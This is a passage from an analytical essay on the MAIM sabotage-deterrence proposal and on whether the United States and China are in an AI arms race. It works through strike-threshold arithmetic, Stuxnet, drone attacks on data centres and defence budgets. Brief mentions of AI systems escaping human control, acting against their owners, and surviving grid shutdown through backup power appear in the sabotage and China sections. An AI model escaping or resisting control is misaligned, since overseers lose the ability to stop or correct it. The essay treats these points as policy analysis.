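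Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the MAIM paper blurs prediction and advice. The prediction is that states will sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence. The advice is that the United States should accept its own vulnerability and help set the rules. Even if the prediction is right, the advice could be bad, for instance if the United States could protect its projects well enough that sabotage would fail. An unsigned comment below the article defended MAIM but conceded that the MAIM paper could have been clearer.

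### When would a state strike?

A simple rule shows what the two sides disagree about. A state that cares only about expected costs and benefits should strike if

q × s × L > C

Here q is the state's estimate of the chance that its rival is about to dominate, s is the chance that sabotage works, L is the loss the state would avoid if it worked, and C is the expected harm from the rival's retaliation. Suppose s is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 20. Under the formula, the state should then strike if it puts q above 0.4, or 40 percent. These numbers are invented, and no government could measure the real ones.

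The state can end up worse off by either overestimating or underestimating q. If it believes q is 0.5 when the evidence supports 0.1, it strikes and loses 20 for an expected benefit of 5. If it believes q is 0.3 when the evidence supports 0.7, it holds back, which avoids the loss of 20 but gives up an expected benefit of 35. Either mistake leaves it 15 worse off than the correct choice would have.

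Even good intelligence would lead to many unnecessary strikes. Suppose the rival is about to dominate in 100 out of 1,000 situations, and the state's analysts are right nine times out of ten, both when the danger is real and when it isn't. They would raise the alarm in 90 of the 100 dangerous cases and in 90 of the 900 harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is correct would then be 50 percent, which is above the threshold. A government that followed the rule would strike after every alarm, and half of its strikes would hit projects that posed no such threat.

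The rule also assumes that successful sabotage removes the danger. If it only delays the project, the state avoids just part of the loss. If the delay is worth 30 instead of 100, the expected benefit is 15 even when the state is certain of the danger, so it should never strike.

The value of a delay depends on how far behind the attacker is. Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months. If China set all the leading American developers back by a year, its own developers would be about five and a half months ahead, provided they survived the retaliation. The United States would then have the same reason to strike Chinese developers.

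Each kind of attack has its own threshold, because quieter attacks are less likely to succeed but also less likely to provoke a war. With L still at 100, some more invented numbers illustrate this:

| Attack | Chance it works (s) | Cost of retaliation (C) | Worthwhile if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 2 | 10% |
| Open cyberattack | 0.4 | 10 | 25% |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 0.7 | 50 | 71% |

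A state could therefore start covert sabotage on a fairly weak suspicion. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series that doesn't claim to speak for the whole institute, reports that players in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence have often done so. The American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept developing AI, only more slowly. Abecassis had not seen spying, hacking or even bombing stop development in any game, though there were few games.

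### Can a state tell what its rival is building?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either government could estimate q well enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he observes that chips and data centres are the easiest things for a foreign government to count, but progress also depends on algorithms and on learning more from less data, which satellites can't photograph. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

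Each state could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was pursuing superintelligence. Or it might miss a new design that put China far ahead. Work spread over many laboratories and sites is harder to follow, and a state that fears sabotage has good reason to understate its progress.

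Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would misread each other even without such a doctrine, and that the threat of sabotage at least gives them a reason to agree to inspections. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a world free of rivalry, but it doesn't show that the inspections would happen. MIRI's essay points out that the plan is circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it, but is supposed to get that visibility by making the threat. To get around this, the state might have to threaten something other than the suspected project, and the rival would probably treat that as blackmail.

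*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that a standoff of this kind requires each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, and that governments could deliberately increase both.

### What would count as crossing the line?

A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a developer can approach superintelligence without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem.

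Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a line. They would not tolerate a rival running a huge fleet of AI systems that design the next generation of AI entirely on their own, which they call an "intelligence recursion". MIRI's essay objects that this is about as late as a state could react. If the process took only days or weeks, nobody could verify it and respond in time. Drawing the line earlier is also hard, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the process taking months to years, which would leave time to act, and that inspections could later support earlier and more precise lines.

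They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the country's power grid.

This example is an imperfect guide to AI, because everyone can see when a power grid fails, but rivals might not notice AI's share of a laboratory's research rising from half to nine-tenths to all of it in the same building, on the same chips. The nuclear threat is also a reason to doubt MAIM itself. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, from the 2018 American nuclear posture review, to argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If a vague threat protects the American power grid, it may also protect American data centres.

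### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI training to Stuxnet, which shows that a state can damage a closely guarded programme from a distance without starting a war. But according to MIRI's essay, the worm probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

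Similar damage would not delay an AI project much. If a worm destroyed 11 percent of the chips in a data centre and the developer carried on with the rest, a six-month training run would take about three weeks longer. Attackers could corrupt the model instead of the hardware, but developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a copy saved before the trouble began. A worm written for one type of chip may not work on another, and operators who notice it can switch off the power before it spreads.

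Physical attacks can do more. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged three Amazon data centres. Amazon said that drones struck two in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). These are believed to be the first deliberate air attacks on data centres (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The facilities went offline, disrupting banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Cooling units, generators and turbines stand outside, so the attackers didn't need to hit the servers. Knocking out some of the chillers can shut down a whole site, according to an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment.

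Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on Bahrain was meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Nobody has established publicly whether it affected American military computing. As a test of MAIM, the attack is more informative about s than about C. Iran was already at war, so it had much less to lose from retaliation than China would if it attacked the United States in peacetime. Iran also wasn't trying to stop anyone from training a model.

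Attacks on the electricity supply may be less reliable. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found two recent cases in which data centres lost their grid connection but on-site backup power kept them running. The paper examines how American authorities might shut down an AI system that had escaped control, but a foreign saboteur would face the same obstacle.

Even a successful strike leaves the researchers, their methods and the backup copies of their models intact, and a large country has many places to train the next model. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He had already criticised MAIM in earlier work at RAND with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller.

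Hendrycks and Khoja think critics underrate what a delay can achieve. Rebuilding takes time, a blocked supply chain could set a project back months or years, and a developer who protects its data centres against attack has less money left for research. They want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until governments can set up something easier to verify, and a delay could be enough for that. It would be much less useful to a state that expected its rival to become angrier and resume the project with better protection.

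### Would the threat invite a first strike?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr found a weakness in threatening sabotage as a deterrent. A state loses its AI project whether it abandons the project or a rival sabotages it, so if that loss is the only penalty, the state might as well try to finish.

The strike rule looks at the attacker's choice, and a similar calculation covers the state that is deciding whether to race. Let holding back be worth 0 and winning be worth W. Let D be the damage that the state suffers from sabotage beyond the loss of its project. If the rival always attempts sabotage and succeeds with probability s, racing is worth

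(1 − s) × W − s × D

With s at 0.5, W at 100 and D at 20, racing is worth 40, so the state races even though it expects an attack. Holding back is better only if sabotage works more than 83 percent of the time. But at a 50 percent success rate, the potential attacker has reason to strike once q passes 0.4. The threat of sabotage can therefore lead to both a race and attacks, because sabotage may work often enough to give one state reason to strike without being reliable enough to make the other hold back.

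Mutual restraint under MAIM can be stable if the prize for superintelligence is finite and either sabotage is reliable or the extra damage, D, is large. If sabotage is 50 percent reliable, D would have to exceed 100, the value of the prize. Some critics conclude that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. They treat the prize as potentially infinite, so that racing always beats restraint. But an infinite prize would justify any gamble with any chance of success, and governments don't act as if they believe the prize is infinite.

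Damage on that scale would mean attacking much more than the AI project. The MIRI essay distinguishes deterrence by denial, in which a state threatens to make a rival's project fail, from deterrence by punishment, in which it threatens to make the rival suffer even if the project succeeds. If sabotage can't guarantee failure, MAIM has to rely on punishment, which is usually more likely to escalate.

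Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Gradual escalation shows it that other states are alarmed, and threatening sabotage if it fully automates AI research may push it towards less dangerous methods. If it ignores every warning and fortifies its data centres, the other states at least know its intentions.

Fear of losing control of AI would also help, because it makes winning less attractive. If leaders thought winning was worth only 20, sabotage that worked slightly more than half the time would be enough to deter them. In the RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the race as a series of games and concluded that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

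A state might also strike because it expects its rival to strike. Arnold describes how both governments could reason that their rival will attack if it thinks they are close to superintelligence, so they had better attack first. The RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block any attack, which is a reason to work faster and in secret.

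Hendrycks and Khoja again attribute these pressures to the race. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If they are right, better protection for model weights also raises the risk of an attack, because a rival who can steal a model has less reason to bomb the data centre it runs in.

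*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to racing because mutual threats should slow both sides down, but warns that if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. The strike rule has the same result, because it removes the milder options and leaves a state to choose between doing nothing and going to war.

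### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

MAD worked under conditions that AI doesn't obviously meet. Wildeford and Delaney list seven, of which five matter most here:

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A missile launch | A judgement about a rival's research |
| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | Developers may hide or disperse their work |
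| Reliable effect | Near-certain devastation | The rival may repair the damage or move elsewhere |
| Control | A warhead can't launch itself | An advanced AI system might act against its owner's wishes |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the consequences | Governments may not believe the threat, or the danger behind it |

Their other two conditions are that the victim knows who attacked and can still hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja consider these irrelevant to MAIM. They argue that sabotage can discourage a developer even if it doesn't know who was responsible, and that a state acts before its rival finishes the project, so it doesn't need to survive an attack first. They add that MAD itself has lasted even though its assumptions often fit reality poorly.

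That answer deals with two conditions but gives up the feature that made MAD stable. As Mazarr explains, peace between the nuclear powers depended on neither being able to disarm the other by striking first, so both could safely wait, even in a crisis. MAIM instead relies on early attacks to keep order, and a state that waits too long may lose its chance.

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This fits their proposal better than MAD does, but it isn't very reassuring. Iran, unlike China or the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Even so, the threat of attack didn't persuade it to abandon enrichment, and the United States eventually attacked.

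A different nuclear idea may fit MAIM better. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies standing in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light one on purpose, since both would burn, but either can make an accident more likely and hope that the other gives in first. MAIM's ladder would probably work like this between nuclear powers. Nobody would believe that China intended to start a nuclear war over a data centre, but an open cyberattack on one would raise the risk of stumbling into war, and that risk would make the threat effective.

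### Can spying look like preparation for attack?

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps make another feel threatened, leaving both less safe. Wyatt Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (CSET, 2021) describes how machine learning could create one in cyberspace. Hoffman imagines states protecting their networks with learning systems that automatically detect and block intruders.

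To deceive such a system reliably, an attacker has to know of a specific flaw in it. Flaws are difficult to find from outside if the system isn't public, so the attacker has a reason to break in long before any conflict, perhaps while engineers are still developing the system. Once inside, it can look for a flaw or plant one.

The defender also has a reason to break into the attacker's networks. Engineers can't make a learning system resist every trick, so the defender is safest if it knows which one the attacker has ready, and the best way to find out may be to look inside the attacker's computers.

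The opponent discovers the intrusion but can't see the motive, because a defender looking for attack tools leaves much the same traces as an attacker looking for weaknesses. Even if the intruder only wanted to protect itself, it may have learned how to defeat the opponent's defences, so the opponent has good reason to be alarmed. Hoffman calls the forecast speculative and bases it on research into machine learning's weaknesses rather than on documented clashes between states.

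MAIM would add to this problem because it requires each state to monitor the other's AI projects closely. An agency that gets into a laboratory's network to check for automated research can also steal the model or sabotage it. If the laboratory's government finds the intruder, it might raise its estimate of q in the strike rule, since the rival may now have the model too. The government may also decide that sabotage is about to begin. Hoffman recommends that states restrain their offensive operations and communicate with adversaries to clarify intentions. The channel for AI talks that Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up in May 2026 might be useful for such communication.

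### Would resilience be safer?

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would protect, disperse and duplicate its own. They would keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their societies for AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), also from RAND, recommends making the American AI ecosystem resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

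The strike rule shows why this might work. If protection cut the chance of successful sabotage from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold for q would rise from 40 to 100 percent, and striking would never be worthwhile. The threshold would also rise to 100 percent if a state became so resilient that it would lose 40 instead of 100 from its rival's success, so it could wait and see instead of striking.

Hardening could be dangerous, however. A rival that sees protection going up may decide to strike while it still can, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja warn against it. Concealed and dispersed projects are also harder to monitor, so estimates of q would become less accurate even as the threshold rose. And if an AI system escaped its developer's control, the protection would also make it harder for others to stop.

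The choice depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one state could disarm the others. In that case, states would do better to build resilience. If fully automated research gave one state an enormous lead within months, its rivals might not have time to adapt and would have a stronger case for stopping the project. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether such a shift in power could tempt states into preventive war, either to secure the advantage or to deny it to a rival.

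MAIM remains a proposal by private individuals, and Mazarr saw no sign that either government was thinking along these lines. Most reports he had seen suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition, not an approaching moment of strategic defeat. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise argued that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It still recommended that the American government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, included military strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to consider. The report also called for diplomatic channels with China about AGI. American officials would need them if Beijing learned of the exercise and mistook it for a plan.

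## Are the United States and China near-peers in an arms race?

MAIM assumes that the United States and China are racing for something neither can let the other have. People called the contest a race long before anyone proposed sabotage as a deterrent. In a 2019 Democratic debate, presidential candidate Andrew Yang said that Americans were "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now", citing China's data and research spending (Foreign Policy, 2019).

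Anyone who calls the United States and China near-peers in an arms race is claiming that they have similar capabilities, that they are competing over weapons, that each builds because the other does, and that one of them could win something. Some of these four claims could be true without the others. People in Washington often add a fifth, that both countries are racing towards AGI.

### Are they near-peers?

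A near-peer is a rival close enough in capability to contest the leader's advantage. China is a near-peer in AI models, since its best ones trail American ones by about six and a half months, but not in compute, because the leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones.

Chinese researchers describe a similar mix of strength and weakness. At AGI-Next, a January 2026 summit in Beijing, Yao Shunyu of Tencent, formerly of OpenAI, said that Chinese teams are confident of reproducing a method within months once someone has shown that it works. He said they are much less willing to bet on an unproven one (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Yao named chip manufacturing and the software ecosystem as the main bottlenecks. A country in this position might follow the leader closely for years without overtaking it.

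Some Chinese commentators are more confident. In a September 2026 essay, Zhou Li wrote that the gap keeps narrowing, and noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked Kimi K3 fourth out of 189 models. Zhou added that Chinese open-weight models cost much less to use than comparable closed American ones, sometimes less than a tenth as much. Prices that low can win customers from better models, so China may compete more strongly in the market than test scores suggest.

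*AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, compared the two countries on measures such as research spending, manufacturing and business adoption, and found mixed results that point to an American lead. It warns that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any conclusion. None of the public measures compares the AI that the two armed forces use, which would matter most in an arms race.

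### Does the spending look like an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of CNAS tested the term "AI arms race" against the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from military competition between the countries, not domestic causes. The countries must also have heavily interdependent foreign and defence policies and roughly comparable capabilities.

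Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25 percent. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 percent growth, seven years at 10 percent and three years at 25 percent. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for an unusually rapid build-up, like the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War.

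Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions about the countries themselves, but not the one about spending. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Doubling that amount in a year would have increased the whole budget by only 0.7 percent. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and described the contest as an "adoption competition", in which the organisation that is better at putting the technology to use has the advantage.

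The latest American budget request weakens this argument. In April 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, asked for $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The department called this a 42 percent increase. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the request for one office that develops autonomous weapons rose about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The Pentagon also requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for what MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, calls a "sovereign AI arsenal". If the $54.6 billion and the $58.5 billion don't overlap, they make up about 8 percent of the request, though some of the money would go to airframes and communications.

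Congress has not approved most of this. The request relied on a separate $350 billion bill that could pass the Senate with a simple majority. That bill included $53.6 billion for drones and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the bill would probably not pass, though the administration still wants the full amount by other means (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). Without the bill, the request falls to $1.1 trillion. The full $1.45 trillion would be a 42 percent increase, which implies a current budget of about $1.02 trillion. The smaller request would therefore increase the budget by about 8 percent before inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold.

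The Senate's own bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That includes another $3 billion for the autonomous weapons office, still more than 13 times its current budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the bill the largest annual discretionary defence investment in American history, adjusted for inflation, but notes that it equals 3.22 percent of the economy, substantially below the Cold War average.

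An arms race also requires a second country whose military spending is growing abnormally fast. China's official military budget grew by 7.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is fast but below the threshold. Outside analysts generally think China's actual spending is higher, and China doesn't publish a figure for military AI. By late 2026, the United States had proposed spending on the scale of an arms race, but Congress hadn't agreed to it, and nobody had shown that China was spending on that scale.

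### Why a general-purpose technology fits the term badly

Countries cannot count each other's AI the way navies count battleships. Scharre compares AI to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks, which armies and civilians both use. He builds on Heather Roff's 2019 argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries".

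A country that uses AI to improve its hospitals and factories benefits whatever its rival does, whereas money spent on battleships is largely wasted if the rival builds just as many. Over time, these civilian uses may also affect military power more than any particular weapon. Scharre gives the example of the industrial revolution. In 1790 Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Europe gained its advantage by adopting many technologies across its economies, and most of that would not have appeared in defence budgets.

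That example also shows a weakness in the spending test. If civilian investment can produce military power, a country could arm itself without much growth in its defence budget. In 2025, American private investment in AI was more than 50 times the $5 billion that Scharre cited for military research in 2020. Scharre answers that most private AI money doesn't go into weapons, and CEPA likewise observes that the leading companies are pursuing profit, not building weapons. But Anthropic built Claude as a commercial product, and the American military has since used it in a targeting system.

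The same is true in China. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, wrote in 2025 in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to its military. They are civilian, but his claim about military connections now looks too strong, given the PLA's dozens of contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

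Scharre suggests that the looser meaning "arms race" has in biology may suit AI better. Predators and prey evolve in response to each other, one becoming faster or better hidden as the other improves, possibly without either getting ahead. Armies could compete over speed in the same way, handing more decisions to machines because the slower side would lose. Decoys and the AI systems that learn to recognise them already develop this way. Such a contest could be dangerous at any level of spending.

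### Is each side reacting to the other?

Two countries can arm at the same time for unrelated reasons. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson separated these reasons in a simple model of an arms race, in which x is one country's armaments and y is its rival's:

rate of change of x = k × y − a × x + g

Here k is how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, a is how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and g stands for every other reason to arm. The rival has an equation of the same form. If neither country reacts to the other, both values of k are zero. The countries can still arm quickly because of g, but they aren't racing each other.

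Much of the American drone request seems to belong in g. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* attributes the request to fighting in the Middle East and Ukraine, where defenders have had to use far more expensive interceptors against cheap drones. China is still part of the reason for the wider budget. The Senate committee named it first among adversaries, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea.

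There is better evidence that China is reacting to the United States. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and closely examines a large subset on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. In many of these, the PLA sought ways to find American naval forces on and under the sea, or to counter American space systems, which suggests that it is responding to particular American strengths. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also wants software to help commanders make decisions, partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers, which is a domestic reason to buy AI even if those officers would be fighting Americans.

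Most of the PLA requests involved small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a sign of experiments and rapid prototyping. Their definition of "AI-related" also covers data management and smart manufacturing, and their collection leaves out classified work. The requests are therefore good evidence of what the PLA wants, but not of how much it spends or what it has put into service.

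The United States and China react to each other most clearly over chips, though this is competition over an industry rather than an arsenal. American officials restricted exports to slow China down, and the Chinese government responded by promoting its own chip industry, even telling companies to hold off buying the H200. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* presents self-reliance in chips as the answer to "external shocks".

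### The case that China isn't racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing to AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that probably wouldn't be enough. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. The government mainly wanted AI to raise productivity and help the economy move away from cheap exports.

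Chinese plans support this interpretation. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, aims to get industries to adopt AI and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may not mean human-level AI.

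Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Transformer also points out that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute. A state that wanted AGI as soon as possible and had far fewer chips than its rival would have good reason to stop spreading them among competing companies. The lack of centralisation is stronger evidence of China's aims than the wording of a plan, because a government could leave a secret goal out of its documents but would find it much harder to hide the pooling of its chips.

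This evidence has limits. Much of the Transformer article is based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two articles aren't independent. A government can also help companies reach AGI without intending to, because the chips and power stations it supports for AI adoption can be used for training too.

### The case that it might be

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective, according to a headline cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025). Transformer discounts such statements because Chinese companies have much less money, contrasting the roughly $2 billion Zhipu AI had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. That comparison soon became outdated. In September 2026, *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가*,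 an article in the South Korean newspaper OhmyNews, reported that Zhipu AI was raising another $5 billion for its next models, computing infrastructure and systems that train themselves entirely.

Zhipu AI's founder, Tang Jie, has suggested that debates about safety may remain low-level until a model reaches true AGI. According to OhmyNews, Chinese companies push ahead while the state decides when to slow them down. That month a national standards committee published the third version of China's AI safety framework, which adds risks from AI agents and autonomous cyberattacks. The framework isn't legally binding, but regulators use it when they assess products. In OhmyNews's view, the rules are meant to keep one accident from halting the whole industry. If so, the government could be helping its companies towards AGI without naming it as a target.

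On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan wrote that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations, and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean only a burst of progress, not a process in which AI rapidly improves itself.

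The essay expresses both alarm and ambition. It insists that AI must always remain under human control and calls for countries to build trust through joint work on subjects such as disaster relief. But it also attacks unnamed countries for restricting exports, and it ends by urging readers to master AI like a swift horse and stand at the head of the tide. A government that really expected an intelligence explosion might also conclude that it had better reach it first.

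The text better supports reading the essay as an expression of alarm. It never mentions a race to AGI or calls for funding to build it, and its closing appeal is to the whole world, in the usual language of party journals. But the essay doesn't call for a slowdown, and the warning takes up one sentence in a long passage about deepfakes, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. When Qiushi's website published a shortened version on 27 November, it kept that sentence and cut the ending, so the editors were evidently comfortable with the warning. Neither version announces a new policy, but the essay makes it harder to argue that the idea of runaway AI has no place in official Chinese thinking.

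### Is there a finish line?

The White House's AI Action Plan promises that America will win the AI race as it won the space race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon, while competition in AI has no end. A country gains a temporary advantage and then others copy it, as they did with reasoning models. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They add that leaders who want that should say so openly.

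They acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly. The lead in the most advanced chip-making machines has lasted for decades because it depends on enormous investment and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI needs chips made with those machines, so the American lead in compute could last much longer than any lead in models.

If AI can improve AI, even a small lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, which would give the race something closer to a finish line. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". Anthropic, among others, has made a version of the argument. It predicted in a pitch to investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Kimi K3's release in July 2026, a little over four months behind the American frontier, shows no sign of such a lead yet.

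Arbel and Tokson reply that growth would have to be exponential for such a lead to last, and that technologies usually show diminishing returns. If the follower stays the same number of months behind, the leader's advantage grows only when doublings speed up and shrinks when they slow down, so exponential growth alone wouldn't widen the gap. The dominance doctrine therefore depends on progress that keeps accelerating or a follower that falls further behind.

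They also expect followers to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. But a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could run far fewer AI researchers, so its AI might improve more slowly. Catching up would also come too late if the leader had already used its advantage to cripple the follower.

Arbel and Tokson make a different objection to racing for superintelligence. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but say that building it before anyone knows how to control it would be reckless. That is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that the winner would gain nothing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast may not benefit even a selfish racer. Companies and governments are hurrying, but that isn't evidence that the winner will be better off.

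Governments may also have the more ordinary goal of getting more people to use their country's AI. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. China promotes its open-weight models abroad and AI adoption at home. The two governments are competing for users and influence over standards, and either could gain a large share and later lose it.

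### Is the closest race between American companies?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies. The state of competition in 2026 supports their view. Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading laboratories change places on the leaderboards from month to month, while Chinese models are usually about half a year behind. American companies would also have a commercial reason to race even if China stopped developing AI. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google.

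In September 2026, OhmyNews reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed slowing the development of frontier models, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported the idea. The newspaper suspects that they also wanted to protect their lead and reassure investors. An American company that slowed down alone would lose ground first to another American company.

Chinese companies are still close enough to affect American companies' choices. China is already a serious commercial rival, because its cheap open-weight models limit what American companies can charge. It would become the main technical rival if the American companies agreed to slow down, and Chinese developers could catch up if they all paused for six months.

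### How well does each claim hold?

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | How far it holds in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries are near-peers | Chinese models trail by months and cost much less to use | American developers have about 16 times the compute | Mostly true of models, false of compute, unknown for military AI |
| The contest is about arms | Thousands of PLA requests for AI; a record Pentagon request for drones and AI | Most investment is private and civilian; Congress hasn't approved most of the new American money | Military competition is real, but nobody has shown an arms race by Wallace's definition |
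| Each side responds to the other | The PLA wants to counter American ships and satellites; chip controls prompted Chinese self-reliance | The American drone request owes much to Iran and Ukraine; China's AI+ Initiative has mainly economic aims | Strongly true of chips, partly true of military AI |
| There is something to win | Early adopters of industrial technology gained wealth and power; self-improving AI might widen a lead | Rivals have copied advances within months; a permanent victory would probably require force | A lead is valuable, but a decisive one remains hypothetical |
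| Both countries are racing to AGI | Leading companies in both countries say they want it; Qiushi discusses an intelligence explosion | Chinese plans set no AGI target, and the state hasn't centralised compute | True of companies in both countries, unproven for the Chinese government |

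## Does calling it a race make it one?

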